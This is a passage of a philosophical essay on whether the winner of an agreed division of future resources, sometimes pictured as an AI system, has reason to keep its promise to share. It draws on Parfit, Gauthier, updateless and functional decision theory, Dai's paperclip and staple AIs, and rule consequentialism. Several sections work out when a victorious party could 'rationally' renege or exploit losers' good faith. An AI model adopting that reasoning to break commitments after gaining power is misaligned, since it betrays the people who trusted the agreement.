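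The chance of exposure matters to a party that is still looking for partners, but a winner no longer is, so it can compare 4 with 3.70 directly. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it. In his main example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and is likely to leave. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. It was rational to take the drug, but that doesn't make it rational to burn the manuscripts.

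Parfit thought that keeping a costly promise could be like burning the manuscripts, an unwelcome side effect of a state that was worth being in. The comparison is a little unfair, because the losers signed in order to get their shares, while nobody bargained for burnt manuscripts. But he was right that a promisor benefits from being believed. The winner gained because its rivals believed it would share, and sharing now does nothing to produce that belief.

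He also pressed Gauthier on when a disposition has to be beneficial. Suppose two people live on a desert island and can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bully threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier at first held that it would be rational for the victim to refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition. Gauthier later weakened this view, saying that a person should act on a disposition only if he still has reason to think that acquiring it made his life go better.

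Parfit then changed the story. The disposition had once saved the victim's life, so it had been a good thing to acquire, and a rescue party had just landed on the beach. It would still be absurd to die over a coconut. He suggested that Gauthier would have to fall back on a weaker claim, that it is rational to act on a disposition if having it is beneficial at the time. This claim gives little support for keeping promises. Someone keeping one agreement may still benefit from being trustworthy because they are negotiating the next, but after a final victory there is no next agreement.

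On Parfit's view, a winner that could stop being trustworthy without losing anything would be irrational to remain so, and therefore could not defend sharing by appealing to its trustworthiness. A winner that could not stop being trustworthy could not use this defence either. Parfit held that a person could have acted otherwise, in the relevant sense, if nothing but his own desires or dispositions stopped him. The strength of a disposition might excuse what he did without making it rational.

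Persuading itself that sharing is rational would not give the winner a reason to share. Gauthier imagined a demon that rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. Parfit added that the demon might reward the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally. The reward would give people a reason to acquire the belief but would not make it true. Similarly, the parties to a division might all do better if they believed that winners have reason to share, even if winners have no such reason.

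### The toxin and the resolute chooser

Gauthier thought that Parfit was judging acts at the wrong point. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts from a story adapted from Hume. Two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart, and each would do better if they harvested both fields together. The one whose crop ripens first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning the help. His neighbour knows this and leaves him to harvest alone. The retiring farmer would like to assure his neighbour sincerely that he will help, but he can't, because he expects to have every reason not to.

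Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle concerns only an intention, with no neighbour involved. A rich scholar who is very good at detecting intentions will pay a person a million dollars if he believes at midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay or not pay before she has to drink, so by morning drinking can only make her ill. Kavka concluded that it couldn't be rational to drink. If she knows this the night before, she will find it hard to form the intention.

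Gauthier thinks she should drink. If she could convince the scholar by having herself strapped to a couch all night, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that releases the toxin at eight, the million dollars would be well worth it. If she simply makes up her mind to drink, she gets the same money without the uncomfortable night. He judges ways of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when she uses them, including the benefit of the promises and intentions they make possible. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating leads to it, even when another act would be better at that moment. People who judge each act separately have to find ways around their own reasoning to get these benefits, and he sees no reason to call such reasoning rational.

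Edward McClennen defended a related view in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will want to do later and makes only plans she expects to follow. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even when she would otherwise prefer to depart from it. Two sophisticated parties to a division would each foresee that they would renege, so they would settle for the gamble, worth 2, or spend resources on enforcers. Two parties who recognised each other as resolute would get the full 3.70 without an enforcer.

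When results depend only on acts and luck, a party with fixed values seldom needs to be resolute, because its best plan is already to do what is best in each situation. In the division, as in the toxin puzzle, the benefit also depends on what someone else expects the party to do. McClennen rejected the assumption that a choice in the middle of a plan should be the same as it would be if the earlier part had never happened. He argued that someone who insists on this assumption will do worse by her own standards than someone who drops it.

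Before the outcome, resolute parties do better by their own standards than sophisticated ones, with 3.70 against 2. But once a party has won, it does better by those standards if it abandons the plan and gets 4. Resolute choice gives the winner a reason to share only if the winner still has reason to care how the plan looked before it won, and a defender of Parfit's view will deny that it does.

### A winner that would have won anyway

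The traveller at the cash machine and the person with the toxin are both better off overall for having made their commitments, but the winner may not be. The traveller loses $1,000 but would otherwise have died, and the person with the toxin gets a million dollars in exchange for a day of illness. The winner has to hand over 5,000 units, and without the agreement it might have kept all 10,000.

In Gauthier's later theory, this difference decides whether it is rational to honour an assurance. It is rational only if honouring it leaves a person better off than if she had given no assurance at all. Someone who promises to meet a friend come what may, forgetting that she has to prepare for an important interview, can break the promise. Someone who offers $100 for something she could have had for $50 should pay, as long as it is worth $100 to her, because she still does better than with no deal.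 A winner could therefore abandon the division if it would have been better off with no agreement, but not just because it might have bargained for better terms.

Gauthier saw that this would release some people who had made sensible promises. In one of his examples, a party wants a neighbour's help and can assure her that it will return the help later. If it does, it ends up with 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. That averages 6.4, compared with 5 if it gets no help, so the assurance is worth giving. In the unlucky case, though, honouring the assurance leaves the party worse off than if it had never been helped, and Gauthier says that it should not honour it. The neighbour can foresee this. She would accept an unconditional assurance, which is worth 10 to her, but an assurance that will be kept only in the lucky case is worth 8, less than the 9 she gets by refusing.

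The division has the same structure. The agreement is worth 3.70 beforehand, compared with 2 for the gamble, but a party that wins would have done better without it, getting 4. On Gauthier's test, a winner that would have won without the agreement should keep everything. Its rival could work this out before signing, so parties that reasoned as he recommends could not sincerely promise each other the division, even though both would gain by it.

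He had earlier defended a view that would bind the winner, on which it is rational to honour an assurance if it was rational to give it and things have turned out in one of the ways the person foresaw. He gave this up because someone who honours a promise after a bad draw knows that the promise has failed to make her life go better. He accepted that, as a result, a rational person may be unable to offer an assurance that would benefit her greatly. This concession fits badly with his own standard for judging ways of deliberating. Parties that followed his earlier view could sign the division and get 3.70 each, while parties that followed his later view would be left with 2.

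The later test may still require some winners to keep the agreement, because making it can change the contest. Because they trusted the division, the losers may have held back from an early attack or joined a research programme that gave the winner its lead. If the winner would have had less than about a 92% chance of victory without the agreement, the gamble would have been worth less to it than the 3.70 it gets by sharing. Even if victory had been certain, a war might have destroyed half of the resources and left the winner with the same 5,000 units it has after sharing.

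Gauthier also lets people test a whole policy instead of a single promise. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutters may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. Similarly, a party may have won partly because it kept its word in many earlier dealings and so gained allies. It should share if its chance of winning without that record would have been below about 92% on the logarithmic scale, or below 50% with linear values. But Gauthier excludes commitments that, if fulfilled once, would lose more than the whole policy had ever gained, and he calls threats of this sort "apocalyptic". For a winner with linear values, giving up half of all future resources could easily be such a loss, unless its record was what made it the favourite.

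The three ways of judging the winner's choice give these results:

| What makes it rational to share | Winner that would have won anyway | Winner that owes its victory to the agreement or to its reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Signing was reasonable at the time | Share | Share |
| The commitment has left the winner better off than it would have been without one | Keep everything | Share |
| Being trustworthy still benefits the winner | Keep everything | Keep everything |

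Parfit's examples are strong evidence against the top row if it covers every disposition that a person had reason to acquire, since it would then imply that the islander should die for a coconut. They are weaker evidence against a view that covers only agreements whose terms named the situation that has now arisen. The division's terms mention victory, but no one's reasons for ignoring threats included wanting to die on the day rescue came. The islander also loses everything, while the winner keeps 3.70 out of 4.

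### Choosing as if everyone knew

Gauthier wanted a theory that would apply to any rational agent, whereas Paul Christiano's *Integrity for consequentialists* offers a rule for people who already judge acts by their consequences. Christiano picks the option whose results he likes best, but when he imagines choosing an option, he pretends that the choice causes everyone to know that he is "the kind of person who picks that option." If he is thinking of breaking a promise, he considers what would have happened if the other person had known in advance that he would break it, even if she clearly expected him to keep it. He decides as if he did not yet know what she had done.

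A winner that followed the rule would ask what would have happened if its rival had known that it would renege. The rival would have refused to sign, and each side would have had the gamble. The winner would compare 3.70 for the split with 2 for the gamble, and it would share. The promise alone wouldn't bind it, since Christiano treats his word as one consideration among others. With linear values, the rule would give the winner no reason to keep an even split.

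Christiano defends the rule by listing the sources of people's expectations, which are past experience with a person and with others like him, his reputation, reasoning about what he is likely to do, and signs of character in his speech and manner. Christiano thinks each source gives him some reason to act with integrity. Together they account for everything people expect, so pretending that his choice directly causes their expectations leads to roughly the same decisions as weighing these reasons separately.

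A small chance of exposure may deter cheating as much as a large one if people react more strongly to cheating they were unlikely to notice. Christiano compares a 50% chance that Alice will notice Bob's bad behaviour with a 5% chance, and gives several reasons to think she will react about ten times as strongly when the chance is 5%. If she wants to deter Bob equally in both cases, the penalty has to be ten times larger. She also has a tenth as much evidence about how people behave when they are unlikely to be caught, so she learns much more from each observation. And people find it especially revealing when someone cheats because he thought he would get away with it.

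This would extend the earlier calculation to rivals who are poor judges. If they see through only 5% of renegers, planning to renege is worth about 3.76, slightly more than honesty. But if exposure would also turn other partners away, honesty is better once that further loss reaches about 1.16. A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that people can rarely tell how likely a cheat thought he was to be caught, so they could hardly adjust their reaction to it. Only the point about scarce evidence avoids this objection, but it requires people to sort their experiences by how likely exposure was, which also seems a lot to ask.

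These arguments do not apply to a winner. The argument about detection concerns cases in which exposure is unlikely but very harmful, whereas a winner's breach is certain to come to light and exposure does it little or no harm. Most of the sources of expectation on Christiano's list also do not apply. The remaining consideration is that the losers formed their expectations partly by reasoning about how the winner makes decisions. Christiano says that some of his considerations matter only because he follows an updateless theory, on which one acts on the policy that looked best before one learned the outcome. For a winner, the case for the rule depends almost entirely on that theory.

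Six years later, Christiano wrote that he still broadly endorsed the essay but had less conviction about the whole subject. He had become more sympathetic to ordinary moral norms for their own sake, and he suspected that his attempts to justify them all by their consequences involved some motivated reasoning. He was less willing to retaliate against people who had not agreed to it in advance, and more sympathetic to the idea that one's cooperation is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. A winner devoted to a single aim couldn't appeal to ordinary norms for their own sake, so the changes in his views leave it even more dependent on unusual theories of choice.

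In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman criticises the rule for giving other people's expectations too much power. Suppose someone is hiding Anne Frank's family from the Nazis. His neighbours would be appalled to learn that he is the kind of person who does this, and the rule seems to count their disapproval against hiding the family. Christiano answered that the neighbours would learn only that he would act subversively if he were deeply opposed to them. Hoffman replied that this is unsafe to reveal, because such a regime punishes people for being capable of opposition. On his reading, the rule gives way as soon as a violent enough gang demands it.

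A winner could face the same pressure from its own side. Its generals may have fought for it because they expected to share in the spoils, and would have deserted if they had known it would honour the division. If the winner has to pretend that everyone knew its choice in advance, it has to count their desertion against sharing, and that could be worse than losing the deal. It might answer that it never led the generals to expect the losers' share. But then it is relying on what it promised to whom, which isn't part of the pretence.

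Hoffman thinks the missing part is integrity of character, which lets people make promises that don't depend on their surroundings. He wants his friends to know that he will stay loyal even if everyone else in their community turns against them. Losers would want this from a winner, whose surroundings change more than anyone's. But Hoffman's reason for integrity is that, in a mostly friendly environment, settled principles serve people better than fresh calculations, and a winner may be about to make the last decision for which it needs such principles.

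Hoffman's other point applies more directly. He used to underestimate how late he would be for appointments because he wanted to be on time. His estimates improved when he set that goal aside and imagined what would happen if he carried out his plan. A winner that applies Gauthier's later test has to estimate whether it would have won without the agreement, and it stands to gain 5,000 by answering yes. Unless it separates what it believes from what it wants, much as Hoffman did, it will probably decide that it would have won anyway.

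### Acquiring a value instead of a policy

An essay on the same forum as Christiano's, *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints*, compares two surgeons in a city that is short of organs for transplant. Neither would ever kill a patient for his organs, Andrew because he finds murder abhorrent and Bob because he thinks the risk of discovery is too great. Most people would prefer Andrew, because Bob might miscalculate, or might correctly notice that in one case nobody could find out. Bob would therefore get more patients if he could become like Andrew.

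A party that keeps agreements because being trustworthy benefits it is like Bob, and after a final victory it would correctly see no risk in breaking them. The essay concludes that the change has to be close to irrevocable, because others will not trust a constraint that a party could remove whenever it found a strong enough argument. It suggests that in practice people should lean into the moral feelings they already have. Commenters asked how anyone could make such a change permanent, and why a consequentialist would not just pretend to have made it. One answered that genuine anger at a lie may be hard to fake.

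If a party changes in this way before the outcome is known, the objection that it could later drop the disposition without losing anything becomes much weaker. Parfit's islander has no attachment to ignoring threats and would gladly stop. A party that has come to care about good faith for its own sake would see becoming faithless as a loss, just as someone who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to them, even if it saved her a great deal of money. If such a party wins, its own values give it a reason to share, whether or not it would have won anyway.

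A party that values keeping its word must still value it enough to outweigh what it would gain by reneging after a win. It also has to acquire that value before it wins, because afterward it will no longer want to. Its rivals have more reason to trust it if it cared about good faith before the contest began, when it had no division to sign and little to gain by seeming honest.

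## Choosing as if the outcome were still open

Under Gauthier's later test, a winner that would have won without the agreement need not keep it, because keeping it would leave the winner worse off than if it had never agreed. Since 2009, writers around the forum LessWrong have developed theories of choice that would bind this winner too. Under these theories, a party that has learned the outcome should still follow the policy that looked best beforehand.

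### Omega's coin

The puzzle behind these theories comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anybody would do. It tells someone that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin landed tails. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. She had no warning, so she could not commit in advance. She will never meet Omega again, so paying would only make her $100 poorer.

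Before the toss, a person who would pay on tails could expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a person who would refuse could expect nothing.

A winner is like the person whose coin landed tails. Handing over 5,000 units lowers its value by 0.30 on the logarithmic scale and brings nothing back. Being a party that shares would have benefited it if it had lost, because a rival that kept its word would then have given it 5,000 units, worth 3.70. The possible gain from the division is about twelve times the loss, compared with a hundred times in Omega's offer. With linear values, the gain from the division is no larger than the loss.

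The puzzle is harder than the case of the traveller stranded in the desert because someone who pays Omega on tails is worse off than someone who refuses.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best results. Evidential decision theory recommends the act people would be most glad to learn they had chosen. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, followers of both refuse to pay Omega, because paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads and is no evidence that it did. But the forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that followers of either theory would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked before the toss.

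Wei Dai proposed a theory without this inconsistency in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He imagined an AI as a program that takes all its memories and observations as input and returns an output. For each possible output, the program calculates what would happen in every way the world might be if it returned that output on this input. It includes even the worlds that its observations rule out, though most of these don't affect the choice because nothing in them depends on the output. In Omega's case, the output matters both in the world where the coin landed tails and in the one where it landed heads. Returning "pay" costs $100 in the tails world and earns $10,000 in the heads world, because Omega's payment there depends on its prediction of what the program would have returned on tails.

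*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes a program that lists every rule assigning an output to each input, calculates each rule's expected value, and picks the best. It then follows that rule for every input. A party to the division has to choose only if it wins, so it compares two rules, sharing after a win and keeping everything after a win. If its rival would share only with a party that shares, the expected value is 3.70 for sharing and 2 for keeping everything. The party therefore adopts the sharing rule, and when it learns that it has won, it hands over the shares without choosing again.

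Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reach similar results by a different route. They compare a decision to the answer on a calculator. Two working calculators will give the same sum for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. In the same way, a good prediction and the choice it predicts both depend on the same reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link "subjunctive dependence" and think people should ask which result of their reasoning would be best, counting everything that depends on it.

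In one of their examples, a woman faces two transparent boxes. Box A holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B only if he predicted that she would leave box A behind on seeing box B full. She sees that it is full. Causal and evidential decision theorists take both boxes. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000, because she calculates that reasoning that leads to leaving it yields $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for reasoning that leads to taking it.

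| Theory | What it compares | Pays Omega on tails | Shares after winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | What each act would cause now | No | No |
| Evidential | What each act would be evidence of, given what one knows | No | No, as far as this contest is concerned |
| Functional | What would follow from each result of one's reasoning, including others' predictions of it | Yes | Yes, if the rival's conduct depended on it |
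| Updateless | How each policy looked before any observation | Yes | Yes, if the rival's conduct depended on it |

### What the rival has to know

The condition in the last two rows matters a great deal. Dai's program pays Omega only if paying makes it sufficiently more likely that Omega predicts payment. With Nesov's sums, a difference of one percentage point is enough. The division has no Omega, and its place is taken by a rival with its own reasons and limited insight. Before the outcome, the two policies are worth:

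| What the rival would do if it won | Policy of sharing | Policy of keeping everything |
|---|---|---|
| Share only with a party it expects to have shared | 3.70 | 2 |
| Share whatever it expects | 3.70 | 3.85 |
| Keep everything | 1.85 | 2 |

Sharing is the better policy only in the top row. In the other two rows, the rival's behavior does not depend on one's policy, so sharing gives up 0.30 in half the cases and gains nothing in the other half. An updateless winner in those rows would keep everything.

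In the middle row, an updateless winner has less reason to keep the agreement with losers who would have honoured it no matter what than with losers who would have honoured it only if they thought the winner deserved it. This is awkward, because a winner who reasons this way exploits good faith. Unconditionally honest losers are protected only if they would have refused to sign with a party they recognised as untrustworthy, because then their decision to sign depends on what the winner is like.

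Between these extremes, suppose that a party's policy of sharing makes a victorious rival more likely to share. For the policy to be worthwhile at even odds, it must raise that likelihood by more than about 8 percentage points. The increase must be about 33 points if the party had an 80% chance of winning when it signed, and about 73 points if it had a 90% chance. Above about 92%, even an increase of 100 points would not be enough.

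A comment under Dai's post shows how the link can fail between AI systems. Two people each design an AI, and the two AIs will play a prisoner's dilemma once and cannot read each other's code. If the designers would defect themselves, they should apparently build AIs that defect, even if the AIs are updateless in everything else. A party whose rival cannot inspect it has the same incentive to make an exception for the division.

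After the outcome, the winner has to work out what the losers would have done had they won, which the losers never had a chance to show. The evidence includes their internal papers, their record in earlier agreements, and the design of any AI system that would have acted for them. The winner gains by reading this evidence unfavourably.

### The case that did not happen

Even if the link was strong, the winner knows that it won. One commenter on Nesov's puzzle objected that once the coin has landed, heads and tails are no longer equally likely, and paying $100 does not improve anybody's chance of getting $10,000. Likewise, the winner would have received the 3.70 after losing, but it did not lose.

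The objection was a reply to another commenter, who had defended paying by imagining that Omega appears and says it would have handed over $10,000 if it had not predicted a refusal. The commenter argued that anyone would then wish to have been a person who pays, and that someone who wants to be a person who does a thing in certain circumstances should do it when they arise. Parfit could accept the wish and still deny that it makes paying rational, for the reason he gave about the drug and the manuscripts.

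Causal and evidential theorists would gladly pay to bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky and Soares, like Gauthier with the toxin, see no point in a theory that makes people pay for such devices when they could simply decide. They also hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make it worse off. Two parties that will renege once they know the outcome violate this principle. Each can expect 3.70 if they hand over the shares before anyone finds out who has won, but 2 if they find out first, so they would pay to stay ignorant.

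*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) rejects the standard behind these arguments. In the transparent-box case, it holds that taking both boxes is rational because doing so guarantees $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who takes only one gets a million. The two sides agree about how much money each kind of person makes but disagree about whether that measures the rationality of an act, so adding up the winnings cannot settle the dispute.

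Judging acts by policies can lead to large losses, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept. In one of their cases, a blackmailer can start a program that will do $1,000,000 of damage unless the victim sends $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of people who would refuse. A person who would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while a person who would refuse loses $900 on average. A functional decision theorist therefore refuses, even after being blackmailed and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake, and so loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000. From the victim's position, this is a much worse bargain than the winner's loss of 0.30, and many people will take it as a reason to doubt the theory.

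The example also shows an advantage of updateless choice. An updateless winner distinguishes fair terms from extorted ones, because a policy of honouring fair terms attracts partners, while honouring extorted ones attracts extortion. A winner that fears an outside penalty does not make this distinction.

A variant of the coin puzzle seems to favour caring about the case that did not happen, but evidential theorists can pay in it for a different reason. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the person would also have paid on the other result. Someone who would always pay makes $9,900 every time, and someone who always refuses makes nothing. A person who knows that she would decide the same way on either result can treat her own payment as evidence that she will receive the $10,000. The winner of a division has no later payment to expect.

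The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* treats the matter as separate from the theory of choice and closer to cooperating with one's past self, and claims that the recommendations stay exactly the same. This is easier to believe, but it makes the winner's reason depend on whether the winner cares about cooperating with its past self. A value system devoted only to filling the future with happy lives might not care about that.

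In Dai's own theory, too, the weights that an updateless program attaches to possible worlds can be read as measures of how much it cares about them. A program that keeps its original weights after winning serves its own aims by sharing, because those aims include what happens in the worlds where it lost. A winner that cares only about what actually happens is not mistaken about its aims if it keeps everything. If rivals could check an AI system's weights, its designers would have good reason, before the contest, to make it care about the worlds where it loses.

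Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, look for a reason that causal theorists could accept. A good predictor may work by simulating the person whose choice it predicts. Someone facing the ordinary version of the two boxes, in which box B is closed, might therefore be the simulation. If she thinks this 50% likely, leaving box A is better by an expected $499,500 (0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000), because if she is the simulation, leaving it causes the predictor to fill box B.

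A winner could similarly reason that it may be a model its rival is running to decide whether to sign. If it is, sharing brings about a deal worth 1.70 more than the gamble. If it isn't, sharing leaves it 0.30 worse off. So even a causal theorist should share if the chance of being a model is above about 15%, provided that the model cares about the world outside it. The argument has some force between AI systems that can copy each other, but almost none for a government whose rival's diplomats formed an impression of it over several months of talks. Cooper and colleagues do suggest that one might identify even with a prediction that involves no literal simulation. They also show that when the predictor's behaviour jumps abruptly as one's policy changes, sometimes no reasonable belief about being a simulation makes causal theory agree with the best advance policy.

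### When the coin is a digit of pi

So far the uncertainty has been about an event, such as who wins a race. Parties might also be uncertain about a fixed truth. Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes two AI systems, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. Omega gives one of them control of the universe according to the millionth digit of pi. The digit is odd, so the paperclip system controls a universe that could hold 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple system would have controlled a universe that could hold 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staple system now asks for control. Before either had calculated the digit, both would have agreed to swap, since each would have exchanged a 50% chance of 10¹⁰ for a 50% chance of 10²⁰. Both gain from this agreement even though their values are linear, because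 without the swap each would control the universe that suits the other.

Dai asks how much of its knowledge the winner should ignore. If it must act as if it didn't know a digit of pi, perhaps it must also act as if it didn't know that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for sharing here too, using Omega's original sums:

1. An AI has to write a successor program that will meet Omega, and Omega's coin is the millionth digit of pi. The AI cannot calculate the digit yet, but the successor will be able to.
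2. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the successor should pay if Omega asks.
3. Deciding that it should pay is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit goes one way and loses $100 if it goes the other.
4. An AI that thinks the two results equally likely will accept the bet, so it will write a successor that pays even after proving which way the digit goes.

If a good theory never needs to bind its successors, the AI should also pay when it meets Omega itself. It must then keep caring about worlds it has proved impossible, which the post compares to accepting bargains that help copies of oneself in a world where 2 + 2 = 5.

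Several readers doubted that the puzzle makes sense. Omega has to know what the AI would have done if it had checked the digit and found it even. If the digit is odd, no correct check could find it even, so there may be no answer. Someone proposed choosing whichever answer has the shorter proof, but others objected that this would penalise an AI for facing a digit that happened to be easy to prove. An ordinary coin doesn't raise this difficulty, because it is easy to describe a toss that landed the other way. One participant in the discussion of Dai's puzzle concluded that an informed winner should take everything, but later withdrew this and ended up not knowing how to think about such decisions.

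Events and fixed truths are harder to separate than they seem. Nesov stipulated that his coin was deterministic, so heads was never really going to happen. A race to build advanced AI may depend partly on which training method works best, and this could be as fixed as a digit of pi. If a winner could escape a division by proving that it was bound to win, a winner with enough knowledge could escape almost any division. For a fact that merely decides who gets power, it seems more reasonable to ask what the parties could have worked out when they signed, although this approach still has to explain how to describe impossible cases.

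A further difficulty arises when parties agree to a division because they are unsure which values are correct. Suppose that deep ecologists and animal welfarists do this, and that later inquiry proves the welfarists right. If the welfarists had always wanted whatever is correct, then if the ecologists had been right, the welfarists would have been glad to see them get everything. So even from the earlier standpoint, the division did not protect the welfarists from any loss, and there is none for the ecologists' gratitude to make up for. The welfarists have a reason to share only to the extent that they suspect the inquiry went wrong. If they had instead wanted their own aims to prevail whether or not those were correct, the truth about ethics only determined who won, and their position is the same as the paperclip system's.

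### Winners elsewhere

One reader of the puzzle about pi suggested that the paperclip system should hand over control for a different reason. In a vast universe, many similar contests are probably taking place, and in about half of them the roles are reversed. This argument does not require the winner to care about a case that never happened, because the other winners are real.

The idea goes back to Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1983 wrote about a game that Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes in simplified form. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose between giving $2 to every other player and taking $5 for themselves. Each player does better by taking the $5, whatever the others do, but if everyone takes it, each gets $5, and if everyone gives, each gets $38. Hofstadter thought that people who know they reason alike should give, because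 whatever one concludes, the others will conclude too. He called this "superrationality".

Oesterheld extends this reasoning to civilizations that can never affect one another. Someone who wants to reduce suffering, but lives in a world with little of it left, can do a great deal for people who value art while giving up little of her own aim. If she does, it is more likely that an art lover in a world full of suffering will do the same for her. People now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) treats it as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly what the others want. For a winning value system, sharing is evidence that its rival also shares in the places where the rival has won. An evidential decision theorist who refuses Omega's request could therefore still share.

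The argument is weakest on how much one winner's choice reveals about another's. Oesterheld himself thinks that superrationality makes little difference to how people on Earth should treat each other, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own decisions provide. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) replies that even a 1% correlation with distant civilizations could matter if there are enough of them, and that the reasoning applies to a dictator who rules alone.

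A large number of civilizations does not settle whether the winner should share, because its choice is also evidence about distant winners that have the same values and would give up just as much by sharing. Suppose the winner adds up value across civilizations and each side has won equally often. Sharing is then worthwhile if the winner's correlation with winners of the rival kind is more than about 8% as strong as its correlation with winners of its own kind. With linear values, an even split would be worthwhile only if the correlation with the rival kind were the stronger one, which is hard to imagine. How much weaker it is depends on how closely a party's way of deciding is tied to its values, and writers at Forethought disagree about this.

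The argument also doesn't apply to a winner that cares only about its own part of the universe. Where it does apply, the agreement itself is almost irrelevant, because Oesterheld concludes that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of one another's values. This may give the losers here more than the division promised them, or much less if few civilizations elsewhere share their aims.

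## Rules that would be best if generally accepted

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. On this view, a winner has to ask what would happen to agreed divisions if everyone accepted a rule that let winners renege, and does not have to ask whether its rival predicted its choice. Rule consequentialists therefore disagree with updateless reasoners about losers who would have kept their word whatever the winner did. An updateless winner has no reason to share with these losers, because its policy made no difference to them.

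### The promisor and the legislator

Before he developed his theory of justice as fairness, Rawls (1955) defended utilitarianism in *Two Concepts of Rules* by separating the reasons for having a practice from the reasons for an act within it. If a boy asks his father why a certain man went to jail yesterday, the father says that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put one another in jail, the father says that it protects good people from bad ones. Only the second answer is utilitarian. Legislators reason this way when they decide what laws to have, while a judge asks only whether the man broke the law.

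Critics had objected that utilitarians would frame an innocent man whenever that deterred enough crime. Rawls replied by describing the institution this would require, which he called "telishment". It would let officials condemn innocent people when they thought it best for society. Nobody could then tell whether a convict was guilty, and everyone would fear being next. So although a single framing might do good, hardly any utilitarian would set up the institution.

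The same method applies to reneging. A practice of "victors' promises" would let a party promise to share the future but take everything if it won. Such a promise would be useless, because the promisor would have something to hand over only if it won.

Rawls thought that the point of promising is to give up one's freedom to decide on utilitarian or prudential grounds, so that people can coordinate their plans in advance. On his view, a promisor can defend breaking a promise by showing that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, among other defences, but not merely by saying that breaking it was best on the whole. Rawls compared that plea to a batter asking for four strikes because he thinks that would be best on this occasion. The same comparison applies to a winner that decides whether to keep the agreed division by comparing 4 with 3.70.

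Rawls also considered a son who makes a secret promise to his dying father. The son might set aside his role as promisor and ask whether the practice of promising should let people in his position do whatever is best. He would find that it shouldn't, because people could then no longer ask for or make a kind of promise they often want. So he would leave the practice unchanged, and as a promisor he would have to keep his word.

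The winner's position differs from the son's in two ways. Other dying fathers will ask for promises, but after a final victory nobody may ever want another division. The winner can also rewrite the rules, whereas Rawls left aside whether the son had any right to act as a reformer. But legislators do not usually change rules retroactively, and Rawls's own definition of punishment requires the law to have existed before the offence. A winner that held itself to a similar standard could abolish future divisions, but it would still have to honour the one it had signed.

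Rawls claimed only that someone inside a practice must justify their actions by its rules. He granted that citing those rules does not help someone who asks whether to accept the practice.

### Hooker's code, measured by the winner's values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* gives the philosopher Brad Hooker's test for which rules to accept roughly as follows. The code to accept is the one that would do the most expected good if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it, and an act is wrong if and only if that code forbids it. Hooker suggests taking "nearly everyone" to mean about 90%. If absolutely everyone accepted and obeyed the code, it would need no rules for dealing with people who break it.

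He counts the effects of accepting a rule as well as those of obeying it, because people feel safer when they know that others accept it. He also subtracts the good lost in teaching it. Suppose that a simple code would produce *n* units of good once people had accepted it, and a complicated one *n* + 5. If teaching the simple code loses 1 unit and teaching the complicated one loses 7, the simple code is better, because it leaves *n* − 1 units and the complicated one leaves *n* − 2.

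Hooker thinks the best code would forbid breaking promises even when keeping them does no good. Liberman, who considers Hooker's the most detailed defence of promising on these lines, explains why. Keeping a promise is often a burden, so people allowed to break promises whenever keeping them brought no benefit would soon persuade themselves that keeping theirs brought none. Others would see this and stop relying on promises.

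In his version, the good to be maximised is everyone's well-being, with some priority for the worst off. A winner that judges by its own values has to maximise those instead. A deep ecologist who asks which code would be best for nearly everyone to accept will choose one that requires them all to put wild ecosystems first. If everyone accepted that code, nobody would need a division. Animal welfarists would choose a different code, so the theory would give the two sides no common rule.

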